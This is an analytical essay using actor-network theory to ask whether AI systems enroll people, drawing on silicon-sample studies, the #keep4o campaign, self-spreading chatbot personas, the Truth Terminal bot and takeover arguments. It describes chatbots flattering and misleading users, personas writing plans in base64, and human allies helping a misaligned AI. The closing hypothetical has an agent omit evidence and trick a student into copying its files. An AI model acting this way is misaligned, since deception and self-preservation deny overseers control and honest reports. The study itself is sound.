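Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. A model can score well on accuracy by predicting roughly the overall average for every group, because most groups aren't very far from it. The low structure score shows that the models captured almost nothing about which groups resemble each other. Groups this narrow probably contain few people, so chance variation in the survey may lower the score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a score that close to zero.

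Extra training on survey data did not fix this. When da Silva and colleagues trained models on answers from Mexico, the models' average moved closer to the Mexican average, but their overall score for representing groups within Mexico dropped slightly.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked at whole people instead of groups. A sample can get the total for every question right and still contain nobody like a particular real respondent, such as a devout churchgoer who wants much higher taxes on the rich. For each real respondent, they found the most similar generated one across 100 questions and measured the distance between the two. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same percentile for real respondents and their nearest real neighbors. A score of 1 means the generated sample covers the population as well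 as a second human sample would, and a higher score means it leaves some people out.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | About 1 | About 1 |
| Statistical model fitted to the real answers and their correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

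The third row is a very crude method that ignores any connection between answers, so it can produce an atheist who goes to church every week. All six language models did worse. The comparison slightly favors the two statistical methods, because they used the real answers of the people they were imitating. The main tests also used fairly small models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models or more reasoning brought some scores close to the crude method's or below it, but no setting that Kumagae and Kaneko tried beat the method in the second row.

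Some models failed by giving answers that clustered around those of typical respondents, while others produced combinations of answers far from those of any real person. Some groups may also be simulated less accurately than others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which applies the method in Singapore, cites earlier work in which simulated answers were more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

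Part of the trouble may come from asking a model to impersonate people one by one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for the percentages cut the distance from the human results by more than half. A model therefore seems to contain more information about a population than its impersonations show, which makes it more useful for describing the population than for simulating its members.

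### Generated answers and anchored larvae

Callon compared counting larvae to counting votes. Counting generated answers is different because the respondents come from outside the population they stand for, whereas the larvae in the bags were scallops from the Bay. Generated answers therefore need checking against real ones before they can be trusted. The bags could also come up empty, and in later years they often did. A model told to answer as a fisherman from St. Brieuc will nearly always answer, so the procedure has no equivalent of the empty bag. The simulated fisherman might well have told the biologists that he supported restocking, as the real delegates did, but his answer would not have revealed that fishermen would dredge the restocked scallops on Christmas Eve.

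How much a sample can support depends on the claim. A single anchored larva shows that *Pecten maximus* can anchor, but restocking the Bay required millions of them, year after year. Similarly, silicon samples estimate average opinion fairly well but are poor at showing which people hold which combinations of views. The average may be enough for a company choosing between two slogans, but not for someone who wants to know how retired farmers will react to a new tax.

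In these studies, any claim to represent people comes from the researcher, not the model. The researcher chooses the population, writes the prompts and publishes the totals, and would be the spokesman if anyone accepted the results. The model supplies the material that the researcher counts, as the collectors did for the biologists.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also speak for an AI system, as they did for the scallops, by saying what it is and what it needs. This would count as mobilization by the AI only if the AI had recruited its own spokesmen, which the scallops did not do.

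The largest case concerns GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from 2024 that many users found unusually warm. On August 6–7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag on the social network X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

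OpenAI restored the model within days as an older model that users could select. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

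The campaign started again. PiunikaWeb (2026) described users organizing on a Reddit forum and planning street protests in San Francisco and other cities. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) presented the campaign as a global coalition of users and developers. According to Gizmochina's *Over 22,000 Sign Petition to Save GPT-4o as OpenAI Retires Popular Model* (2026), some subscribers cancelled, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time.

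Both the campaign and OpenAI claimed to speak for ChatGPT's users. The campaign had 22,000 signatures, while OpenAI had a figure showing that only 0.1% of daily users chose the old model. Even that small share would be 190,000 people if ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, a figure in circulation in 2025, and it leaves out anyone who liked the old model but didn't look for it in a menu. Still, the campaign could not speak for the great majority of users, who had moved on without complaint.

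Campaigners and outsiders also disagreed about what the campaign wanted. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, an analysis from the campaign's side, sorted 41,085 posts by theme and found that 44% concerned the company's power over its models and its decisions to retire them. It takes this as a sign that the campaign is about accountability and not just attachment. The campaign has an interest in that conclusion, since critics had treated its members as unwell. But even this analysis found that the most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was a trusted relationship with it.

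### Users who post for a persona

Some users published texts that their chatbots had written. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong on September 11, 2025, described these users, drawing on hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. Starting around April 2025, users reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character with a name and a personality, usually while they were using GPT-4o. They then posted less about their other interests and filled their accounts with the character's writing, much of it about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness.

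Some went on to circulate "seeds," short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores," stored descriptions that let users revive a particular character later or on another company's model. Others founded forums, published manifestos or campaigned for AI rights, including a right to memory between conversations.

Lopez calls these characters parasitic when they harm the user, for example by feeding false beliefs. The original post called projects "a very consistent development." In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, Lopez put projects at about 30% of cases. That is a lot, given the work involved, but it means most of these users never took on a project.

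Lopez looked for accounts that fit a pattern, so these cases cannot show how common the pattern is among ChatGPT users. In the discussion under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez mentioned 115 recorded cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. People who kept their chatbot's writing to themselves would not appear in the collection. Lopez also lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group, these traits may just be common among people who post a great deal about such things. Lopez had few full transcripts, which are the best evidence of who suggested what.

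*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is a more systematic study of conversations in which people developed delusions while talking to chatbots. AI sentience is a recurring theme in them. In one log, the user brought articles and the opinions of acquaintances as evidence against an "emergence," and the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something suppressed. In another, the user supplied a large amount of text about AI consciousness. Either the chatbot or the user can take the initiative, even among people who end up with similar beliefs.

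*Mind Viruses* (2026) bred self-spreading ideas among language models in a laboratory. The texts that spread often mentioned resonance, persistence and the model as a carrier of memory, much like the ones on Reddit. The imagery therefore probably comes largely from the models, though the researchers picked out the themes by hand and the starting prompts already contained them. The experiment doesn't explain why a person would post such a text.

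### Did the model mobilize them?

GPT-4o had certainly affected the people who defended it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for months has taken on a role as its companion, and may fight to keep it. But football fans will also march to save a club, even if its players never asked them to. For the model to have mobilized its users, it would have had to give them the idea of speaking for it, or at least push them toward doing so.

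Some observations would separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the model mobilized its users | If the users organized themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts from campaigners | The chatbot suggests a campaign first | The user brings up the idea and asks for help |
| Many models receive the same news that they will be withdrawn | GPT-4o proposes protest much more often than other models | The models respond in much the same way |
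| Withdrawal of other products | Few comparable campaigns | Comparable campaigns |
| The months after the withdrawal | The campaign fades | The campaign continues |

The last two rows favor the users. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), users flooded Reddit with grief and anger, and the company began restoring the feature within weeks. Replika's chatbots were much less capable than GPT-4o, so a campaign like this doesn't need a sophisticated AI to organize it. Lai also notes hashtag campaigns against changes to Twitter and Facebook, where users had no chatbot to defend.

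The #keep4o campaign also continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on a Google developer forum, reports that the movement made a submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and uses that submission to argue against the withdrawal of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But OpenAI left GPT-4o available to software developers at first, so some campaigners may have kept talking to it.

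*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners, and found that members reassured one another and campaigned against the stigma of these relationships. Lai found that posts complaining of lost choice were about twice as likely as others to make claims about rights (27.7% against 14.9%). This fits the view that users were reacting as customers to a company's decision, but it is weak evidence, because complaining that OpenAI forced the change on you is already close to making a claim about rights.

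The best evidence on the other side comes from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. As quoted by CivAI, roon received "quite a few" messages asking for GPT-4o's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o." Nobody has published a count, and readers can't tell from a message's wording whose idea it was. A user who wants the model back might ask it to write the letter, as Marta asked hers to write to Paul. The model also would have no information about its retirement unless somebody supplied it or the model looked up the news.

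The case for mobilization by the model is stronger for the users who spread seeds, because some seeds contain requests to copy them. CivAI reproduces part of an exchange in which two chatbots planned how to spread their ideas. They named roles such as "Glyph Seeder" and "Anchor Tester" and gave recruits the first task of pasting a prompt into several AI systems and reporting back. In writing, this is very close to what Callon's biologists did in their reports. But the chatbots wrote the plan in base64, an encoding that few people can read by eye, and Lopez presumes that the users who passed the messages along no longer knew what was in them. If so, those users could hardly have accepted the roles the plan gave them.

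One commenter on Lopez's post offered a simpler explanation. If these users believed that a sentient being was in trouble and that posting strange texts would help it, they were acting out of misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought that the chatbots had also made users feel more important. The two accounts are compatible. A chatbot may convince someone that it is suffering, and a decent person who believes this may decide to help without further prompting.

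*Persona Parasitology* suggests that the pattern of text itself is what spreads, with neither the user nor the chatbot's character in charge. A chain letter works this way. It offers its reader the role of copying it next, and the versions that persuade people to copy them become more common. If this is right, the texts should have split by late 2026 into distinct types, some suited to long private relationships and others to public forums. A dated archive of posts would show whether they had. Such a text could gather many carriers without anything planning it, and like the starfish, it would be a poor candidate for an enroller.

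### When the model, the users or the company defects

Dissidence came from several directions, and the users were the first to leave. According to CivAI, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after August 2025. Lopez connects this with the withdrawal of GPT-4o, but the model was back within days. The restored version may have been weaker, as many users suspected, or the break may have been enough to end a habit. Accounts also stop posting for ordinary reasons, and Lopez does not compare these accounts with other Reddit users over the same seven months.

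Some people left because the chatbot's claims were too obviously false. One publicly apologized for all their posts and blamed ChatGPT for bringing on a psychosis. These users had been repeating the chatbot's claims to strangers, and now told the same strangers not to believe those claims. The fishermen did something similar but never explained why.

A change of model is a different kind of defection, because the thing people were speaking for is no longer there. To the user who missed Rui, GPT-5 was somebody else in the same chat window. Those who wrote spores hoped to move their character to another company's model, and Lopez reports that this often worked. Lai found few such attempts among the #keep4o posts, and thinks users who saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model could only protest, because they could not move it elsewhere.

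Their protest could succeed only if OpenAI agreed. The company gave way in August 2025 but refused in February 2026, when it had newer models that it considered good substitutes. The fishermen of St. Brieuc could sail into the reserve and take what they wanted, but the protesters had no such option because only OpenAI could switch GPT-4o back on in ChatGPT. The obligatory passage point, if there was one, was the company. The model was not indispensable to OpenAI, however much its supporters needed it.

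Finally, the AI can disown the people who speak for it. CivAI quotes a user who had believed for six months that a ChatGPT character might be conscious. After a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the character's claims, the user asked the character whether any of it had been real. It answered, "We were trying to please you." Lopez doubts this answer too, since a chatbot that says what its user wants to hear may do so again when the user becomes skeptical.

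A chatbot's statements about its own wishes depend a good deal on who is asking, whereas a larva holds on to the nylon or lets go regardless of what the biologist hopes. Lopez even found characters that opposed the talk of spirals, apparently because their users did. So two people who disagree about what GPT-4o wanted may both be quoting it correctly.

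## Is the enroller the model, its developer or both?

If we can't tell from GPT-4o's own statements what it wanted, we also can't tell from them whose project its defenders had joined. OpenAI built the model and decided when to withdraw it. The model wrote the sentences that people grew attached to, and users protested its withdrawal. One could treat the model as a device through which the company enrolls its users, or as the enroller itself. One could also treat the association of model, staff, operators and users as the enroller.

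### The company and its towline

On the device reading, the company is the enroller and the chatbot is its tool, as the nylon bags were for the biologists who enrolled scallops. The biologists chose the depth, the mesh and the stuffing, and the bags held whatever larvae drifted in. Similarly, the company decides what the chatbot is for, which replies training rewards, who may use it and what they pay. When a question at the end of a reply keeps Marta typing, the company gains a little more of her attention, but nobody has identified anything the chatbot gains.

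Singhal explains this through a mechanism that Latour called *delegation*. A speed bump enforces an engineer's instruction after the engineer has left, and a trained model similarly keeps applying the judgments that went into it. Sometimes the delegation is explicit. In the written principles for its Claude models, Anthropic asks a model in doubt to consider how a thoughtful senior employee of the company would react.

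Venturini (2023), in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Latour saw people on both sides of the board when a chess computer beat Garry Kasparov, because the computer relied on centuries of recorded games and the work of hundreds of IBM programmers. Venturini is less worried about a rogue machine than about companies that depend on advertising. He expected a loop in which AI systems write, people share whatever they think recommendation algorithms will promote, and the popular results help train the next systems. If chatbots come to hold people's attention this way, the enroller looks like an industry rather than a single model or its developer.

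The comparison is flawed because a towline can't change what it offers the larvae. When they stayed away, the biologists had to redesign the collectors. A chatbot can try something else in its next reply without anyone at the company knowing. Someone there may have wanted Marta to use the product more, but probably no one decided to discourage her from calling Ines.

### Behavior that nobody put there

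Singhal concedes that delegation isn't faithful copying, and that training sometimes produces behavior that none of the contributors anticipated. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o further on a narrow set of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. "Delegation" is a strained word for this, because the model wasn't carrying out anyone's instructions.

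This is the best opening for the agent reading, on which the model enrolls people because it defines roles and adjusts its offers in ways nobody specified. It needn't have chosen its ultimate purpose. A salesman on commission did not design the vacuum cleaner or decide that the firm should sell vacuum cleaners, but he does recruit customers, and two salesmen with the same product may recruit quite different ones. (Whether the model must also have intentions is the dispute with Pickering over again.)

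Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses actor-network theory to argue that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool. The paper draws on an existing distinction between crimes *with* AI, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and crimes *by* AI, where the system's own departures from predictable behavior play a part. We can't use the theory to decide which group a case belongs in, because it would also count a burglar's crowbar as an actor. Campedelli's stronger argument is that recent AI agents plan, communicate and adapt to one another, and that the results can surprise the people who deployed them.

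Unforeseen behavior alone doesn't support the agent reading, since a drug can have a side effect that no chemist foresaw without recruiting the patient. The behavior must also be the kind of thing an enroller does, such as offering someone a role and then changing the offer when she objects.

A company can also foresee a pattern without foreseeing any particular sentence. A manager who pays salesmen only on commission doesn't know what they will tell customers, but he can guess that some of it will be exaggerated. Similarly, nobody at a chatbot company wrote the reply that called Marta considerate, but training on approval made such replies more likely, and developers now know this. In such cases the model produces the wording, but its tendency to give such replies comes from a choice that people made and could change.

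### Everyone who had a hand in it

On the association reading, it is a mistake to look for a single enroller. Singhal borrows Latour's idea of a *composition*, an action with no single author because each contributor's goal changes as it passes to the next. Venturini lists some of what made recent systems possible, including people's online posts, graphics chips, a new mathematical design and cheap money for investors. Companies then hired people to judge the systems' answers, because early systems trained on web text had picked up racist stereotypes.

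Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is not an individual's property in the first place. It is something people attribute to one another, and it depends on who has to answer for what happened. Following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, they divide it into two parts:

- *Flexibility* covers controlling one's behavior, designing it to accomplish something, and foreseeing how others will react.
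- *Accountability* covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to.

A comparison of six definitions of an agent or of autonomy from 1990s AI research found that only one contained any element of accountability. An accompanying example describes a person who walks, drives a car, or sits behind the wheel of a self-driving one. The traveler is the same in each case, but it gets harder to say who is accountable for an accident.

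Their view explains blame better than it explains recruitment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between the model and the debaters, anyone who mistook the model for a person attributed its arguments to someone who did not exist, but the arguments were still persuasive.

The association also needs a limit, and a reasonable one is to count only those that define the roles, change the offer, or decide whether it goes out. A model, its developer and its operator could all qualify. If being necessary were enough, the power company would have enrolled Marta too, because a model can't run without electricity. Callon's biologists needed a boat and somebody to make the nylon, but he counted neither as the enroller.

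With that limit in place, "both" can be a precise answer, because one person can hold several roles. Marta is a subscriber on terms the company set. If she accepts the model's suggestion of a few evenings' talk, she also becomes someone who confides in a chatbot. It makes sense to identify the enroller separately for each role.

### Objection, replacement and gain

To tell the readings apart, it would help to observe whether the recruiting continues after the operator objects, whether it changes when another model takes over with the same instructions and tools, and whose project benefits from it.

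| Observation | Model as device | Model as enroller | Association as enroller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator objects | Recruiting stops | It continues, or the model finds a way round | It stops, but others could have stopped it too |
| Another model takes over | Little changes | People get different offers, or none | Some roles change and others stay |
| Somebody's project gains | The company's or operator's | One found in the model's output that no person set | Several at once |

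None of these observations is decisive alone. The first can't be made if the operator never objects. If replacing the model changes nothing, the two models may share a habit, such as the flattery that Cheng and colleagues found in 11 models. Gain is the weakest evidence because someone can benefit without enrolling anyone, as a beach café does when it sells more coffee on the day of a cleanup.

OpenAI ran a rough version of the replacement test when it made GPT-5 the default. Most people went on using ChatGPT, which suggests that the company held them in the role of customer. The user who missed Rui lost a companion, so that user's role depended on the particular model. The UK AI Security Institute's scenario also suggests that the particular model matters, since newer Claude models put less pressure on the software maintainer.

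### What Truth Terminal wrote and what Ayrey chose

Truth Terminal is the hardest case to assign. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand, put the chatbot on X in June 2024. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that it had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025. Ayrey made it by further training a Llama model, which Meta lets anyone download, on transcripts of his attempts to talk Claude Opus into saying things it shouldn't.

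According to Blake Dodge's profile in Solana's *Slop World*, Ayrey wanted a copy of himself, but a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused him. The resulting personality was cruder and more attention-seeking than he had intended. The subject it brought up most was a mock religion based on an obscene image from an old shock site. The religion came out of an automated conversation between two Claude models, and Walker writes that Ayrey's goading helped it along. The behavior was therefore unforeseen in the way Singhal allows, though most of its ingredients came from Ayrey, Claude and the internet of the early 2000s.

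Accounts differ on how independently the bot posted. According to *Truth Terminal*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong, it posted autonomously from June 17. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) also call it autonomous in *Truth Terminal*, an episode of their investment firm's podcast. Ayrey told Walker that it cannot post without him. If it seems about to write something truly harmful, he prompts it for more possible replies and tries to pick the one that best represents its intent. "I can't cheat," he said. "I have to let it tweet." Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, adds that Ayrey chose which posts it answered and filtered out racism.

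Ayrey is probably right about this, since he runs the system and has little reason to play down the independence that makes it famous. His role also makes the posts hard to interpret. If a model produces ten replies and a person publishes one, the published posts reflect that person's taste as well as the model's tendencies. Readers would need to see the other nine to know how much the person's choices mattered. Ayrey himself asked, "But what is the agent here?" in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

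### Who paid, and for what

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the first large payment in July 2024. According to the timeline on LessWrong, his interest began with an image in which Ayrey showed what the bot would do with $5 million. Andreessen began talking with the bot in public and asked whether it would accept a grant. The Daily Dot reported that the bot answered with a list that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security," and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin.

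The model did bargain, and Andreessen accepted its terms, but becoming its patron seems to have been largely his own idea. Ayrey says Andreessen first checked with him privately that the bot was truly autonomous. If so, Andreessen was paying for the novelty of an independent AI. He did not respond to Walker's request for comment. The journalist Burt Helm describes the gift as an apparent bid to fund Ayrey's project. In practice, it was hard to give to the bot without giving to Ayrey, because he managed its wallet, as he said in a post that IQ.wiki quotes.

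The larger sums came from a *memecoin*, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. On October 10, 2024, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an anonymous user replied with a link to a new coin named after it, GOAT for short. Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and it replied yes within twelve minutes. He told Walker that he had looked through its possible answers, found an endorsement in basically all of them, and approved the post.

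A person created the GOAT coin, though Lazar notes that Ayrey had signaled in August that he meant to do something similar. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* corrects the story, which many people heard, that an AI had created it. The coin's market capitalization (the latest price multiplied by the number of coins) peaked at over $1 billion and later settled at around $80 million.

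Traders sent large amounts of GOAT and other coins to Ayrey and the bot. Walker explains that people who hold a memecoin often give some of it to a public figure, hoping that the figure will promote it and raise the price. If these traders had the same motive, their gifts are poor evidence that the bot had enrolled them, because they were trying to enroll the bot as their advertiser. Some used threats instead. Dodge reports that the bot once posted about a coin after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

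Timaite and Castelle end their paper by asking whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return, a question they suspect will sound absurd. The traders had done this a year earlier. By that measure, they were treating the bot, or at least the bot and Ayrey together, as an agent with obligations. Their belief that the bot was an AI also affected the price of GOAT, which Lazar says plummeted when somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts.

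### Applying the tests

When Ayrey objects to what the bot does, he can restrain it. Lazar writes that the bot can act only through him. Ayrey later built a filter that reduced its dealings with cryptocurrency, and he keeps some of its posts off the internet. He could not stop strangers from making thousands of coins in its honor, but those strangers were recruiting one another.

Still, if the model had enrolled its own operator, he would seldom object, and by this test the lack of conflict would look just like control. Ayrey, whom Lazar calls the agent's agent, told Agnew that the model's humor and stickiness had persuaded him to act on its behalf. He told Walker it was like a badly behaved dog that was now, in a sense, walking him.

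I put some weight on Ayrey's testimony, since people usually know when something has charmed them into extra work. But he designed a project in which he asks a chatbot what it wants and then tries to provide it, so he did part of the enrolling himself. The filter also shows that he could refuse the bot when its popularity with traders became a nuisance.

Nobody has tried replacing the model. The nearest comparison is an AI account called Fi, which also inspired a coin that never took off. This is some evidence that Truth Terminal's particular writing mattered, but Fi also had a different audience. On October 29, 2024, hackers seized Ayrey's personal account and used it to promote a coin of their own. Dodge writes that the culprit cheated people out of money. Those buyers responded to posts that neither Ayrey nor the model wrote, so Ayrey's name was apparently enough for some traders.

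Ayrey could easily test this properly by putting another model behind the account for a few months, still choosing the replies himself, and comparing the number of new followers, conversations and gifts. If followers left while traders kept sending coins, that would suggest the original model had attracted the audience but not the money.

The gains went to several parties. By late October 2024, Ayrey reported holding 1.25 million GOAT, then worth over $800,000. He hired a team, and two venture capital firms and an independent investor now fund his research lab. Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, thinks the project shows how people will soon use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money." The coin's early holders could sell to later buyers, some of whom lost money. The bot gained a very large audience for the fart jokes, poetry and thoughts about its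 mock religion that it had described as its purpose.

For Truth Terminal, the answer depends on the role. The model probably did most to win the followers, because they came to read what it wrote. The model and Ayrey jointly endorsed GOAT, since the model wrote the endorsement and Ayrey could veto it. The speculators mostly enrolled themselves, though whoever made the coin helped a good deal.

### Mitew's network

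In *Eldritch Technics*, Mitew (2025) reads the same case through actor-network theory, treating Truth Terminal's apparent autonomy as an effect of the relations among its creator, its training data, other AI models, its users and its hardware. Much of the record fits this reading. The mock religion would not have existed without Claude, the posts needed Ayrey's approval, and the price collapsed when traders briefly stopped believing in the AI.

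The reading is less helpful for distinguishing these relations. Ayrey could stop a post, but the hardware could do so only by breaking down. Timaite and Castelle criticize actor-network theory in general for failing to address power and accountability, and listing the operator beside the hardware is an example of that failure.

Mitew then goes beyond actor-network theory by borrowing from object-oriented ontology, a philosophy in which every object has capacities that its relations never fully reveal. He concludes that the bot has a hidden core of its own. This claim seems hard to disprove, because a strange post would confirm it, while a dull post wouldn't count against it if the core could still be hidden.

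Mitew also attributes to the bot a "resistance to containment protocols," a phrase that the abstract of the later version, *Eldritch Agency* (2026), repeats. But the paper describes no incident in which the bot got round a restriction. Dodge reports that it wrote about not wanting to be deleted and about moving to other computers, but there is no sign that it tried to prevent its deletion or to move. Mitew concludes that rules built on containment must give way to more adaptive ones, but containment seems to have worked in this case, where it consisted mainly of one man deciding what to post.

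### Who has to answer for it

Actor-network theory doesn't rank the actors in an association, but a buyer who lost her savings on GOAT would still want to know who was responsible. Singhal uses the theory's vocabulary without its wider claims about what exists, and so can add a rule that Callon didn't need. Under this rule, the whole association acts, but only its human members and institutions have to answer for the result. How much each must answer for depends on what they knew, what they had the power to decide and whether they could have stepped in.

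Under this rule, Ayrey is the main person answerable for the endorsement. He knew that the post could move the price, and nothing went out without him. That doesn't mean he did anything wrong, but he is the one who should explain the decision, and "the model said yes every time" is only part of an explanation. Meta released the underlying model but had no say in the post. The coin's anonymous maker knew a great deal but is harder to find. If Ayrey had let the bot post freely, which he told Walker would be "irresponsible," he would have to answer for that choice instead.

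The three readings also call for different remedies. If a company is using its model as a device to recruit users, retraining the model may achieve little, because the company still has its reasons for wanting users hooked and can build another. Fines or limits on what the company may charge for would do more. If the recruiting comes from behavior peculiar to one model, a fine that leaves the model running won't help the people who are talking to it. Where an operator approves each message, as Ayrey did, the easiest safeguard may be to require the operator to keep the rejected drafts.

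Calling the model the enroller also risks shielding its developer from responsibility. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing," in which companies escape liability by treating their products as legal persons. The researcher Madeleine Elish described how human operators can take the blame for machines they barely controlled. Singhal reverses this idea for AI models, arguing that blaming the machine protects the people behind it. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

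Ayrey has set up a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's coins and intellectual property until the law allows an AI to own them. He presents this as good stewardship, and it may be. But if the bot owned its wallet and endorsed another coin that then collapsed, a court could perhaps empty the wallet. After that, the buyers would have to pursue a person, most obviously whoever had approved the post.

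## Does enrollment match the alignment concern about human cooperation?

Truth Terminal attracted money, followers and volunteers, but one man could still block any of its posts. Alignment researchers worry about an AI system that gathers this kind of help when nobody can restrain it. They call a system *misaligned* if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Such a system would need people's help, at least for a while, and might try to recruit them. This sounds much like enrollment, but Callon wanted to explain how three biologists gained influence over others, whereas alignment researchers want to know what an AI system would do with such influence.

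### Why a misaligned AI would want allies

Human allies already appear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of the "cognitive superpowers" that a machine far more intelligent than people might have. According to Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, these include manipulating human psychology and quickly producing great wealth for the machine or its human allies.

Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument a more careful form that doesn't require such a machine. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out his premises in a table. They begin with systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion, and that understand fairly well what power over people would get them. They end with such systems permanently disempowering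 humanity. Recruiting people is one of several ways to get there, and the argument for it goes like this:

1. A misaligned AI would gain from having more power.
2. It lacks some means that people have.
3. It could get them by persuading, paying, deceiving or threatening people.
4. So human cooperation is a route to takeover.

The claim about power rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with most goals. The claim needs a strong version of this idea, on which AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence are too weak to support that conclusion. By analogy, a bakery would usually be better off with a second oven,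 but it doesn't follow that it will try to acquire every oven in the country. Even if Thorstad is right, a misaligned AI might still seek that much power.

Karnofsky sets this question aside. He asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether those systems could succeed. His argument is therefore not evidence that the systems would try.

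He doesn't think the AIs would need to be cleverer than people. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. But the copies would run on machines that somebody could unplug, so they would need property of their own. Human allies could rent servers and buy premises in their own names, making the arrangement hard for the authorities to detect. In return, the AIs might give these allies inventions or instructions for making money.

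Carlsmith adds human labor, which would matter more if more of the world's machinery still needed people to run it. He says a system could get it by paying people, including those willing to break the law; by promising them wealth, power, health or happiness; by persuading them, honestly or deceptively; or by coercing them with physical threats or blackmail. A system might also lobby officials, back a political candidate, or spread distrust among the people who would otherwise stop it.

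There is some evidence that AI systems can recruit people. Models have persuaded people to sign petitions and give away money. But the effect on giving doesn't seem to have lasted, and there is little sign that AI agents have got much work done through RentAHuman. An ally who rents a server for an AI system has to pay for it every month and keep it secret. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it non-trivial, since a system would face monitoring, opponents with their own AI, and perhaps other misaligned systems with different aims.

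More recently, Anthropic's summary of a 2025 experiment compared a misaligned model to an *insider threat*, a trusted colleague who starts to work against the company. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the summary. An insider doesn't need many new allies, because people already read its emails and act on its requests. The staff who restocked the shop in Anthropic's office acted on a Claude model's requests, harmlessly and under an arrangement that the model hadn't made.

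### One funding campaign, told twice

Suppose a county funds a flood-forecasting project. A language-model agent makes the forecasts and answers the mail, and a hydrologist named Ruth supervises it. In June the council will vote on whether to renew the funding. The finance officer, Mr. Hale, would rather rely on the free national forecast. By the day of the vote, the agent has won the help of local farmers, an insurance company and a graduate student named Tom, and the council votes to renew.

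In Callon's terms, the agent begins by defining the others. The farmers want to get their sheep off the low fields in time, the insurer wants fewer claims, and the council wants to avoid blame. The agent tells each of them that they need the local forecasts, which makes the project an obligatory passage point. It sends the farmers free text alerts for each field to loosen their tie to the national forecast. The farmers accept but ask for drought warnings too. The insurer offers to pay for two river gauges if it can see the readings. The agent agrees to both requests, so the flood project now covers water levels in general. Tom stores a copy of the agent's files on a university server. In June the agent presents a letter signed by 60 farmers and speaks for all 400 in the county. Nobody contradicts it, so the translation has succeeded for now.

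An alignment researcher would first note that Ruth told the agent to forecast floods and never asked it to raise money. The agent worked out that it couldn't forecast floods if the council closed the project, so it tried to prevent the closure. Its report to the council left out that the national service had predicted the last two floods just as well. The agent also told Tom that copying its files was a routine backup, though the copy would let it keep running if the council voted no. The farmers understood what they were agreeing to, but Tom and the council did not. The researcher would worry that the agent will deceive people whenever they threaten its work, and would want to know what it might do when more was at stake.

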